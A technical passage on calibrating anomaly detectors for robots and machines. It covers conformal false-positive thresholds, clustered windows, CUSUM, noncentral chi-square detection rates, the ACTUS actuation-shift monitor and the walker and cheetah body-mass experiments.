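With a small calibration set, it matters exactly which score serves as the threshold. *Conformal* methods give a precise rule. To get an FPR of at most $\alpha$ from $n$ calibration scores, sort them from smallest to largest and use the score with rank

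$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule selects the 96th.

This follows from a counting argument. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks when sorted with the 100 calibration scores (ignoring ties). It exceeds the 96th calibration score only if it takes one of the top five ranks, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. With the 95th score as the threshold, the probability would be 6/101, or 5.94%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector.

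The same rule is often written as a *p-value*, as in Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With $s_i$ for the calibration scores and $s$ for the new one,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the alarm sounds when $p \le \alpha$. This makes scores from different detectors comparable. As Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, an operator with an ad hoc threshold cannot say how often it will flag normal observations by mistake.

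The counting argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new normal input would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable, but calibration recordings from a single afternoon may not be exchangeable with later normal inputs if normal operation varies between sessions.

In 2012, Laxhammar and Falkman applied the idea to surveillance of moving objects such as ships in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*. Their detector recomputed the score of every past example whenever a new one arrived. Their 2015 paper, *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, proposed a version that needs less computation, and its alarm rate on recorded vessel tracks was close to the chosen rate. This version suits a frozen encoder with a fixed density model,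 since the calibration scores need computing only once.

### How much the realised rate varies

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected, but the operator has only one set and uses the resulting threshold for months. If the windows in that set happen to have unusually low anomaly scores, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise extra false alarms for as long as that threshold is in use.

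Bates and colleagues describe this variation exactly. For independent scores without ties, the long-run FPR that results from one calibration set follows a beta distribution,

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor .$$

With 199 scores and a 5% target, $\ell = 10$ and the threshold is the tenth-largest score. The mean FPR is 10/200, exactly 5%. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the mean FPR equals the target only when $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, which is why sizes such as 199 and 999 are popular. Otherwise, rounding makes the mean FPR slightly lower than the target.

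*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so here the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{201}} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten give an FPR between roughly 3% and 8%. For a 10% target, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keep the rate between 8% and 12%.

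Small targets need much more data. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is the score at rank $\lceil 0.999(n+1) \rceil$, which exceeds $n$ when there are fewer than 999 scores. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is then infinite, so the alarm never sounds. With exactly 999 scores, the threshold is the largest one, and relying on a single score makes the FPR imprecise. Its standard deviation is as large as its mean, and there is a 13.5% chance that the true rate is more than twice the target. Matching the relative precision of the 5% example would take 9,999 scores.

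An operator who wants assurance about the FPR for a particular calibration set can use the beta distribution to choose a stricter threshold. With 199 scores, using the sixth-largest as the threshold instead of the tenth-largest makes it at least 90% likely that the true FPR is no more than 5%. The average FPR falls to 3%, but the detector misses some shifts that the lower threshold would have caught. This calculation assumes that the operator fixed the target in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive a more conservative correction that covers all thresholds at once. In their example with 1,000 scores, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

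### Windows from the same episode

So far we have treated every score as independent, which is unrealistic for a robot's camera. Overlapping windows are nearly identical, and even windows a minute apart have the same lighting, floor and starting position.

Suppose a calibration set has 20 episodes of 500 windows each. If raising an alarm in one window has a correlation of only 0.1 with raising one in another window of the same episode, the standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

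$$\frac{20 \times 500}{1 + 499 \times 0.1} \approx 196 .$$

At this correlation between windows from the same episode, 10,000 windows from 20 episodes estimate the false-positive rate about as precisely as 196 independent windows would. Recording more episodes improves the estimate, but recording longer ones hardly helps, because 20 episodes of any length can never give more precision than 200 independent windows.

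Each episode should go entirely to fitting or entirely to calibration. If windows from one episode alternate between the two, the calibration windows nearly duplicate the fitting windows, so their scores are too low and the threshold is too.

Dependence aside, a monitor checks many windows, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If an episode has 50 independent windows and each has an FPR of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

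$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92 .$$

If the 50 windows in an episode were identical, the per-episode false-positive rate would equal the per-window rate of 5%. Real episodes fall somewhere between identical and independent windows, and the per-window rate alone does not determine where. With independent windows, a 5% per-episode rate would require a per-window rate of about 0.1%, and setting that threshold requires roughly a thousand independent calibration scores.

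Calibrating on whole episodes is simpler. The operator takes the highest score in each held-out normal episode and applies the conformal rule to those maxima. An episode raises a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole episode, however strongly its windows depend on each other. The monitor can also raise an alarm before the episode ends. Laxhammar and Falkman noted that checking a score continuously doesn't increase its false-alarm rate if the score never falls as the trajectory grows, which is true of a running maximum.

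Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, calibrated a monitor this way for a robot that reads industrial gauges. They scored pairs of video frames and kept each video's maximum score, trimming the videos to equal length because longer ones have more chances to produce a high score. One of their two calibration sets had 45 videos of successful readings. Those 45 maxima cannot support a conformal FPR below 1/46, or 2.2%, however many frames the videos contain.

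### Adding up weak evidence

An alarm based on the maximum score detects a single very strange window, but it would miss a slightly worn joint that might make every window a little strange without pushing any of them over the threshold. A sequential test handles this case better because it adds up evidence over time.

The best-known one is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total $g_t$ that starts at zero and changes with each new score $s_t$:

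$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - c).$$

The constant $c$ is slightly above the average score in normal operation, so the total $g_t$ tends to fall back to zero when operation is normal and climbs when scores stay high. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

If scores are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, CUSUM with $c = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ gives a false alarm about once in 940 windows. If a shift raises the mean to 1, CUSUM detects it after about 10 windows on average, while a single-window threshold with the same false-alarm rate takes about 52. This advantage disappears for a very large shift, because either method can detect it from the first shifted window.

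These figures hold only if the scores are independent. If high scores on normal data cluster in time, the CUSUM total climbs during each cluster and false alarms become much more frequent. The episode-level method solves this too. The operator runs CUSUM on each held-out normal episode, records the highest total, and sets $h$ by applying the conformal rule to those peaks.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* uses a different sequential test, the generalised likelihood ratio, which compares how well the recent data are explained by the best-fitting shift and by no shift. The test runs on a frozen world model's prediction errors, with a false-alarm target of 5%. The errors vary more than the simple theory allows, so the paper fits a correction that keeps false alarms at the intended level. The theory also predicted which shifts would take longest to detect, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95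 between predicted and measured delays in every environment.

Combining p-values is a less safe way to pool windows. Fisher's method sums $-2\log p$ over the windows and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. Bates and colleagues showed that this fails even for independent windows, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, and a set with unusually low scores makes them all too small. With three times as many test windows as calibration scores, and large numbers of both, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 20.5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is above 71.7%. They also derive a corrected version of the test.

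Normal operation can also drift, for instance as a camera ages. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) reweights the calibration scores according to how accurate past predictions were. Any threshold that adapts to recent data may also adapt to a slowly developing fault. Laxhammar and Falkman described a related problem with adding every unflagged example to the normal data, and suggested that a person check the alarms and keep confirmed anomalies out of that data.

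### Fitting, calibrating and choosing the model

A detector uses data to fit the density model, to set the threshold, and to choose settings such as the PCA size, the number of mixture components or the encoder layer. Using the same data for two of these steps can make the result unreliable.

If the threshold is set on the same data used to fit the density model, the scores are too low. The 200 fitting windows, for example, averaged 63.7, while new windows averaged 95.5. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026), a study of machine vibrations, found that a threshold set this way for a false-positive rate of 0.1% gave rates from 0.05% to 16.6% on other normal recordings.

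Choosing settings on the calibration set is a subtler mistake. Someone who tries 20 PCA sizes and keeps the one with the fewest calibration alarms has selected partly for luck, so the detector will tend to raise more false alarms on new data. Settings should be chosen on the fitting data, and the calibration set should be used only after the detector is final.

Choosing a detector's settings on a known shift makes its TPR on that shift a poor guide to its TPR on untested shifts. Suppose someone tries several PCA sizes on a walker with triple torso mass and keeps the size with the best AUROC. The FPR is still valid if the calibration data weren't used to choose the size, but the detector has been tuned to heavy torsos and is no longer strictly one-class.

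Such choices are common, though papers don't always emphasize them. Rippel and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues used a small set of anomalies to tune how they combined scores from different layers. Ho and colleagues compared the 90th, 95th and 100th percentiles on test videos that included the anomalies, and judged the 90th the best balance. Zhao chose the rule for routing the cheetah's windows to different corrections after looking at known shifts. Reporting accuracy at the best possible threshold depends even more on anomalies, because nobody can find that threshold without labelled ones. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) describes such figures as unsuitable for validated production software.

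Any known shifts are still worth using. It is fairer to choose the settings on some families of shift and test on others, for example by tuning on heavier bodies and testing on changed friction. Tuning on a torso with three times the normal mass and testing on one with five times is a weaker check, because only the size of the shift changes.

### Thresholds from four or eight images

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied detectors that had only four or eight normal images per category. They scored images with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and the PCA residual from SubspaceAD. They used photographs of manufactured products, in 15 categories from the MVTec dataset and 12 from VisA.

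Four or eight images are too few to hold any back for calibration, so each image was left out in turn and scored with PCA fitted to the others. Four images give four calibration scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(4+1), or 20%. With eight images it is 1/9, or about 11%. Both are above the target false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so the detector could never raise an alarm at those targets. It therefore had no false alarms, but it also found no defects.

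A target of 20% is attainable, and there they tested normal images with mild corruptions that were absent from the calibration images:

| Change to the test images | MVTec, 4 images | MVTec, 8 images | VisA, 4 images | VisA, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
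| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |

The figures are average false-alarm rates. With eight images, the rule's effective target can only be 1/9, or about 11%, so even the 13% results on MVTec are a little high. The rates also differ widely between products. With noise and four images, the rate exceeded 20% in nine of the 15 MVTec categories and about 48% in a quarter of them.

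Noise raised the scores of normal images by only about 4% in the median MVTec category, and categories with larger rises generally had larger increases in false alarms. In VisA, the scores barely changed. It isn't clear why the encoder responds so differently to the two collections.

Thai and Nguyen call these alarms false because their detector is meant to find defects, and a noisy photograph of a good product shows no defect. For a monitor meant to report any change in conditions, the noise is itself a shift and the alarm is correct. Before calibrating, the operator has to decide which changes count as normal and include examples of them in the calibration set.

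They also tried to borrow calibration data from other products. This gives hundreds of images, but a threshold for an unseen product requires evidence about how products differ, so the unit that counts is the category. Suppose a threshold causes no false alarms at all in $n$ independently chosen categories. To be 95% confident that the average rate for a new category is at most $\alpha$, without further assumptions, one needs

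$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05 ,$$

which means at least 14 categories for a 20% target, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. After setting some categories aside for building and proposing thresholds, the study had three or four left for this check. In all 960 configurations its procedure returned a threshold that never raises an alarm.

Counting images instead of categories gave a usable threshold in between 37% and 60% of the cases in each experiment. That threshold is valid for further images from the same mix of products, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a new product. The same problem arises with a fleet of robots, because a million windows recorded on three robots still provide only three examples of how robots differ.

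## What theory predicts about small and large shifts

A calibrated threshold sets the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate depends on how far a shift moves the embeddings, and we can calculate it if the ID embeddings are Gaussian. The same calculation shows when a detector that catches a shift of one size will also catch shifts of untested sizes.

### The chance of catching a displaced cloud

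Suppose the ID embeddings follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the detector has exact values for both. A shift adds the same vector $v$ to every embedding and leaves the spread unchanged. *Whitening* rescales the embeddings so that they have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is then just the squared length of $w$. The ID embeddings form a round cloud centred on zero, and the shift moves the centre of the cloud by a distance $\Delta$, where

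$$\Delta^2 = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = \lambda .$$

Because the cloud is round, we can turn the axes until the displacement lies along the first one. With $g_1,\dots,g_D$ as independent standard normal numbers, a shifted embedding has the squared distance

$$d^2 = (g_1+\Delta)^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_D^2 .$$

This is a *noncentral chi-square* distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom and noncentrality $\lambda$. Its mean is $D+\lambda$ and its variance is $2(D+2\lambda)$. The direction of the displacement does not appear in this distribution, so the TPR depends only on the number of dimensions, the threshold and $\lambda$.

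With the 5% threshold for Zhao's 64-dimensional walker detector (83.675 in the *Chi-Squared Critical Value Table*), the noncentral distribution gives these detection rates:

| Displacement $\Delta$, in standard deviations | TPR of the Mahalanobis detector | TPR of a test that knows the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 3 | 20% | 91% |
| 4 | 38% | 99% |
| 5 | 62% | over 99.9% |
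| 6 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The detector reaches a true positive rate of 95% at a displacement of about 6.9 standard deviations. At half that displacement, the rate is about 26.5%.

These numbers are poor because a shift of three standard deviations is hard to detect in 64 dimensions, where a normal embedding already lies about 8 standard deviations from the mean. The shift raises the average squared distance from 64 to 73, an increase of 9, while the squared distances of normal embeddings have a standard deviation of 11.3.

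The last column is for a test that measures embeddings only along the direction of the shift and raises an alarm when one lies more than 1.645 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. It reaches a TPR of 95% at a displacement of about 3.3. The difference between 3.3 and 6.9 comes from not knowing the direction of the shift in advance.

### Why extra dimensions hurt

For outliers with a displaced mean, *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) proves that the expected gap in squared Mahalanobis distance between an outlier and a normal point does not depend on the number of dimensions. In our example the gap is $\lambda$. The random variation in the distance grows with dimension, so the same gap becomes harder to detect. For a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 5%, the displacement must be about 3.9 standard deviations in two dimensions, 6.9 in 64,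 8.7 in 192 and 13.3 in 1,280.

This gives PCA a benefit besides saving parameters. At this level of performance, cutting 1,280 dimensions to 64 roughly halves the displacement needed, so PCA helps whenever the 64 kept components retain more than about 52% of the displacement's whitened length. If they retain less, the detector would do better with all 1,280 dimensions, at least with enough data to estimate the covariance well.

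*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found this kind of dilution in a real network. The ID data were small photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD data were similar photographs from another collection with 10 classes. The OOD images had larger distances than the ID images along the 120 directions with the most variance, but similar distances along the rest. The remaining directions contributed a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference, leaving an AUROC of 0.75. Rippel and colleagues, by contrast, found the most useful information in the low-variance directions, so relying on only the high-variance or only the low-variance directions is risky when the shift is unknown.

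The paper's remedy is to subtract the distance to a second Gaussian fitted without class labels. A detector with a single Gaussian cannot use this remedy because its Gaussian is already fitted without class labels, so the two distances would be equal and the score would always be zero.

Hotelling's $T^2$ test checks whether the mean of several measured variables differs from a given value. Perlman (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling’s T²-test*, describes it as the most powerful test among those whose results don't change under any invertible linear recombination of the variables. So the Mahalanobis formula is hard to improve on without some knowledge of the shift.

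A test on fewer variables can have more power than the joint test if the tester knows which variables to use. Das Gupta and Perlman showed in 1974 that power falls as variables are added at a fixed noncentrality, which Perlman cites in the journal version, *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection*. In the simplest case, with two variables and three observations, Perlman found that the better of the two single-variable tests has more power than the joint test for many very large and many very small shifts. But the operator of a one-class detector usually doesn't know which variable is better.

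The noncentrality in Hotelling's test also grows with the number of observations $N$. For a monitor that averages the embeddings of $N$ independent windows before scoring them, it becomes

$$\lambda = N\Delta^2 .$$

A shift of one standard deviation triggers the alarm in only 6% of single windows, but the average of 48 independent windows would detect it 95% of the time. Forty-eight overlapping windows from one episode would detect it much less often.

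### From one magnitude to another

If the detector works on a tested shift, theory predicts that it will also work on a larger one. Our TPR is exactly the upper tail of the noncentral chi-square distribution, a function that radar engineers also use to calculate the chance of detecting a target. In *On the monotonicity, log-concavity and tight bounds*, Sun, Baricz and Zhou (2010) proved that this function rises strictly with $\lambda$.

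Their proof uses the fact that a noncentral chi-square variable with noncentrality $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ has the same distribution as the sum of one with noncentrality $\lambda_1$ and an independent nonnegative variable. Adding a nonnegative variable can raise a score above the threshold but never lower it below.

If a larger shift moves the embeddings further along the same path, away from the ID mean, a detector that catches the small shift will therefore catch the larger one at least as often. Under the Gaussian assumption, only the whitened distance from the mean matters, so the path can bend as long as this distance never decreases.

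The ordering in the table doesn't depend on an exact Gaussian shape either. Suppose the whitened cloud has heavier tails than a Gaussian but is symmetric, with a single peak and convex contours. If a shift moves this cloud rigidly outwards along a straight line, the share of embeddings within the alarm threshold never increases. The numbers in the table would therefore change but stay in the same order.

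We can infer much less about a small shift from a result on a larger one. The theorem implies only that the detector will catch the smaller shift less often, at a rate that could be as low as the FPR. A TPR of 100% on a tripled mass therefore gives no information about the TPR on a mass that is 10% too high.

There is one weak exception. Sun and colleagues also proved that the logarithm of the TPR is a concave function of $\lambda$, which means it lies on or above the straight line between any two of its values. If the TPR is 95% at some displacement and 5% at zero, it must be at least

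$$0.95^{1/4} \times 0.05^{3/4} \approx 10\%$$

at half the displacement, where $\lambda$ is a quarter as large. In 64 dimensions the true value is 26.5%, so the bound is safe but loose. It also requires knowing that the smaller shift moves the embeddings half as far, which the physical size of the shift doesn't tell us.

An operator who has recordings of one known shift can estimate the displacement. The average squared distance is $D$ on ID windows and $D+\lambda$ on shifted ones, so the difference between the averages estimates $\lambda$. Suppose the averages are 64 in normal operation and 89 when a robot carries a 2 kg load. Then $\lambda$ is 25, the displacement is 5 standard deviations and the TPR should be about 62%. If the displacement is proportional to the load, a 1 kg load gives a displacement of 2.5 and a TPR of 14%, and the detector will catch a 4 kg load almost every time. The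 proportionality is a guess, but recordings at another load would test it.

### How the ordering can fail

The argument concerns displacements of the embedding, and a larger physical change doesn't always produce a larger displacement.

The encoder might be insensitive to the change, in which case the displacement is zero at every magnitude and the TPR equals the FPR. This can also happen over only part of the range. For instance, a robot's controller might compensate for a small extra load, so that the robot's motion changes only when the motors reach their limit.

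PCA may also have removed the direction in which the embedding moves, and making the shift larger then doesn't help.

Saturation is a milder problem. Once a robot is heavy enough to fall over, adding more weight has little further effect on its behavior, so the embeddings may stop changing. Larger shifts are still no harder to detect than smaller ones, but even a very large shift may be missed. If the displacement levels off at 5 standard deviations, the TPR levels off at 62%.

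A path that enters another cluster of normal data does reverse the ordering. Suppose a machine has two normal modes, whose embeddings form equal clusters centred on 0 and 10 along one direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. A GMM with a 5% FPR raises an alarm when an embedding is more than about 1.96 from both centres. Now a fault occurs while the machine is in the mode at 0:

- A displacement of 5 puts the embeddings in the empty space between the clusters, and the detector catches 99.8% of them.
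- A displacement of 10 puts them on top of the other cluster, and the detector catches 5%, the same as in normal operation.
- A displacement of 15 puts them beyond the second cluster, and the detector catches 99.9%.

Someone who tested only displacements of 5 and 15 would probably conclude that the detector detects every displacement in between. A single Gaussian would be no safer, because it would also miss the displacement of 5, as it missed the half-open valve. A monitor could solve the problem by also reading the machine's commands, which aren't in the embedding and would show that the machine wasn't supposed to be in the second mode.

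The shifts considered so far move the cloud without changing its spread, but changes in spread can matter more than displacement. If a shift leaves the mean alone but doubles the variance in every direction, the 64-dimensional detector catches it 98.5% of the time. If a shift moves the mean by 5 standard deviations and halves the variance, the average squared distance is 57, below the normal 64, and the TPR is about 0.4%, compared with 62% when the variance is unchanged. This could happen when a fault makes a machine move less. For example, a partly blocked joint may cause unusual jerking that raises an alarm, while a fully blocked joint leaves the robot standing still in a fairly ordinary posture.

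None of these problems is visible in the FPR, and the Gaussian calculation can't show how common they are in trained encoders. Measuring that requires experiments that apply the same shift at several magnitudes, such as Zhao's tests with different torso masses.

### Looking only where a shift can go

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested a noncentral chi-square law on a frozen LeWorldModel. Its method, ACTUS, monitors the gap between the predicted and observed embeddings instead of the density of the embeddings.

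It looks for *actuation shifts*, in which a robot doesn't quite carry out the planner's commands. A miscalibrated axis or a slipped joint might rotate every movement by 10 degrees or shrink it by a fifth. Li and colleagues describe such distortions with four numbers for movements in a plane (rotation, a gain that scales both axes equally, a gain that scales them differently, and shear) and six for movements in space (three rotations and a gain for each axis).

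An obvious way to monitor prediction errors is to add up their squares, which the paper calls the *residual energy*. To see why this is insensitive to small shifts, let $\varepsilon$ be the model's ordinary prediction error and $u$ the extra error due to the shift. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \varepsilon + u\rVert^2 = \mathbb E\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon]^\top u + \lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

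If the ordinary errors average to zero, the middle term vanishes and the shift adds only $\lVert u\rVert^2$ to the energy, so a shift a tenth as large adds a hundredth as much.

In practice the ordinary errors don't average to exactly zero, and the middle term can have either sign. A shift that cancels some of the model's bias lowers the energy. Reduced gain can lower it too, because the robot moves less and smaller movements are easier to predict. This explains how the AUROC of residual energy could fall to 0.44 on the weakest shifts.

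ACTUS instead uses the predictor to work out where an actuation shift would push the prediction error. It calculates how the predicted embedding would change if the action were rotated very slightly, and does the same for each other kind of distortion. With four kinds, this gives four directions among LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions. Let the matrix $J$ hold these directions as columns, and let $\delta$ hold the sizes of the four distortions. For small shifts, the residual $r$ (the observed embedding minus the predicted one) is approximately

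$$r \approx J\delta + \varepsilon .$$

The method then projects the residual onto those directions, giving less weight to directions in which the model's errors are usually large:

$$s = J^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r, \qquad F = J^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} J .$$

Here $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the prediction errors in normal operation. The average of $s$ is $F\delta$, so halving the shift halves the signal instead of quartering it.

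A simplified example shows how much it helps to know the direction of a shift. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 192 whitened dimensions, and a fault shifts the prediction error by 1 in a known direction. Over 20 independent transitions, the total energy rises by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 88. The sum of the components along the known direction also rises by 20 on average, but its standard deviation is only about 4.5. The energy is noisier because it includes the other 191 directions, which contain no signal.

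### The test on 254 shifts

To get one score for a window of $n$ transitions, Li and colleagues add up the individual values of $s$ and $F$, giving $S$ and $F_{\text{sum}}$, and compute

$$\Lambda = \frac{S^\top F_{\text{sum}}^{-1} S}{\kappa}.$$

The factor $\kappa$, estimated from normal runs, is the correction for the extra variability of the prediction errors. According to the theory, $\Lambda$ follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with

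$$\lambda = \frac{n\,\delta^\top \bar F\,\delta}{\kappa},$$

where $\bar F$ is the average of $F$ over the window. The number of degrees of freedom is $K$, the number of possible distortions. With four instead of 64, a TPR of 95% at a 5% FPR requires a whitened displacement of only 4.3 standard deviations, compared with 6.9.

The law also predicts the AUROC, through the approximation

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\sqrt{K+\lambda}}\right),$$

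where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For $K=4$, an AUROC of about 0.75 corresponds to $\lambda = 3.6$. Doubling the shift makes $\lambda$ four times as large and raises the AUROC to about 0.95. Halving it lowers the AUROC to about 0.58, and the operator would need four times as many transitions to make up the difference.

The team tested these predictions in three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, and handling a cube with a robot arm. They used the released LeWorldModel networks with frozen weights. The 254 shifts included rotations of up to 45 degrees, gains between 0.5 and 1.25, and small shifts chosen to be barely detectable. With windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC was always within 0.05 of the theoretical curve. Predictions made from normal recordings alone, before applying any shift, were within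 0.04.

The agreement is good across tasks, kinds of distortion and magnitudes. The projected score beat residual energy by up to 0.38 AUROC. It also beat the strongest alternative in each setting by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every method was close to perfect. The alternatives included detectors trained on labelled examples of the same shifts used in the test, and these were competitive only on the strongest shifts.

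It is unclear how much of this carries over to a density model on embeddings. The experiment covers actuation shifts of a known form and tests prediction residuals, so it doesn't directly test the 64-dimensional calculation above. Conditions were also more favourable than for a density model that scores a single window, because the score adds up contributions from 20 transitions, and sums tend towards a Gaussian even when their parts are not Gaussian. ACTUS also needs the commanded actions, the predictor and a list of possible distortions, whereas a density model needs only the embeddings.

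The main limitation is that the four or six directions cover only the listed faults. A heavier torso, for example, doesn't rotate or rescale the commands, although its effects might partly resemble a reduced gain. Li and colleagues propose flagging faults outside the list by the energy that these directions leave unexplained. But this energy is still a sum of squares over nearly all the dimensions, so small unlisted faults would presumably remain hard to detect.

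### A floor that more data cannot lower

More transitions should make smaller shifts detectable, since $\lambda$ grows with $n$, but Li and colleagues proved that this stops working when the model's error differs between recording sessions. For example, if the camera sits at a slightly different angle in one session, the model may consistently mispredict in a way that looks like a one-degree rotation. Every transition in that session contains the same error, so averaging over more of them cannot remove it.

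With a single distortion, and session errors that have a standard deviation of $\omega$, the noncentrality can never exceed

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\delta^2}{\omega^2},$$

however many robots and transitions the session contains. If sessions typically differ by 2 degrees, a 2-degree fault has a $\lambda$ of at most 1. At a 5% FPR, the detector catches it no more than 17% of the time. A 4-degree fault has a $\lambda$ of at most 4 and a TPR of at most 52%.

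The remedy is to record some normal operation in the same session and measure the fault relative to it. The session error then appears in both recordings and cancels out. This works only if the operator can be sure the robot was working normally during the reference recording.

A density model should face much the same limit. If it is fitted to data from many sessions, its covariance includes the differences between sessions, so a shift in the same direction as those differences becomes small in whitened units. Fitting to a single session leaves those differences out of the covariance, and the next session may then trigger the alarm even if nothing else has changed.

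### Correcting the fault, and a test on a real arm

Because the projected score measures the distortion as well as detecting it, the planner can correct for it. If ACTUS estimates that every movement is rotated by 10 degrees, the planner rotates its commands 10 degrees the other way. In the block-pushing task, actuation shifts reduced the success rate from 87.3% to 65.0%, and this correction raised it to 86.2%. A planner that received the true distortion at the same moment reached 86.4%. On the harder cube task, the correction raised success only from 37.8% to 43.2%, below the 52.0% reached without a shift.

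Methods that retrain part of the world model during use did much worse. AdaJEPA, which had done well on unfamiliar object shapes, lowered block-pushing success to 62.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that such methods may absorb the actuator fault into the predictor, because they fit many parameters to only a few transitions.

It was better to wait for an alarm before correcting. When the team applied the correction from the start, success under shifts improved by less than one percentage point, but success on the cube task in normal operation fell by 7.5 points because the estimator detected distortions that weren't there.

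The method also worked with DINO-WM. The alarm went off for all 113 tested shifts and for none of the held-out sets of normal runs. But in the simulated correction tests, the detector pooled 50 episodes with the same fault, which is a lot of evidence for one alarm. A single robot running episodes in sequence took up to sixteen episodes to gain 86% of the improvement it would have gained from knowing the true distortion.

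The real-robot test used a small SO-101 arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and a separate LeWorldModel trained on each camera's recordings. Across 13 shifts, the measured and predicted AUROCs had a correlation of 0.84. The theory still ranked the shifts fairly well, though a correlation is a looser test than the 0.05 margin in simulation.

In the most striking case, the team introduced a 10-degree offset in the base joint that the arm's joint sensors could not detect. ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's error when it repeated the same movement without a fault.

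The arm's effective gain also varied between normal recordings, so the team followed the theory and measured every shift relative to normal operation in the same session. They then drew three shifts at random and kept their values hidden until after the session. The corrections achieved 92–94% of the error reduction that the true values would have given.

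## The walker and cheetah experiments with changed body mass

Theory predicts that a detector that catches a shift of one size will also catch larger ones, as long as they move the embeddings farther from the ID mean. Zhao tested this on a frozen world-model encoder by making a simulated robot's torso heavier in steps, up to eight times its normal mass.

### Two robots, two density models and a separate routing rule

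Both robots come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. The walker has to stay upright and walk forwards, and the cheetah has to run as fast as it can. Zhao trained the controllers at normal body mass and didn't retrain them when the mass changed.

The monitor runs alongside the controller and scores 64 principal components of each JEPA embedding, with a single Gaussian for the walker and a 16-component mixture for the cheetah. The alarm threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate on in-distribution windows.

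The study also uses a *nearest-centroid rule*, whose results are easy to confuse with the detector's. A centroid is the average embedding for one condition, such as normal walking or a torso of triple mass. The rule assigns each new embedding to the closest centroid by Euclidean distance, and that assignment determines which correction module, if any, adjusts the controller's actions. The rule needs recordings of known shifts, ignores covariance and has no calibrated false-positive rate. The density detector is the relevant method for a one-class monitor, but for several of the most interesting shifts Zhao reports only the nearest-centroid rule's results.

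### Five heavier torsos

The density detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on both robots. At the 5% threshold, the TPR was above 95% for torsos of three and five times the normal mass, and also for masses of four, six and eight times, which calibration did not use. In the Gaussian calculation for 64 dimensions, a 95% TPR requires a displacement of about 6.9 standard deviations, so the heavier torsos must have changed the walker's embeddings a lot.

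In a strict sense, all the changed masses were unseen shifts, because a one-class detector fits its density model and sets its threshold on ID data. The distinction between known and new masses matters only if the known ones influenced some other choice, as they may have done with the PCA components. The detector uses the same 64 components as the nearest-centroid rule. If the PCA was fitted to data that included heavy-torso windows, it would have tended to keep the directions in which heavy torsos differ from normal ones.

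The new masses were also fairly easy cases. Four times the normal mass lies between the two known values, and six and eight times lie above them. The results therefore support the theoretical prediction but do not test it very hard.

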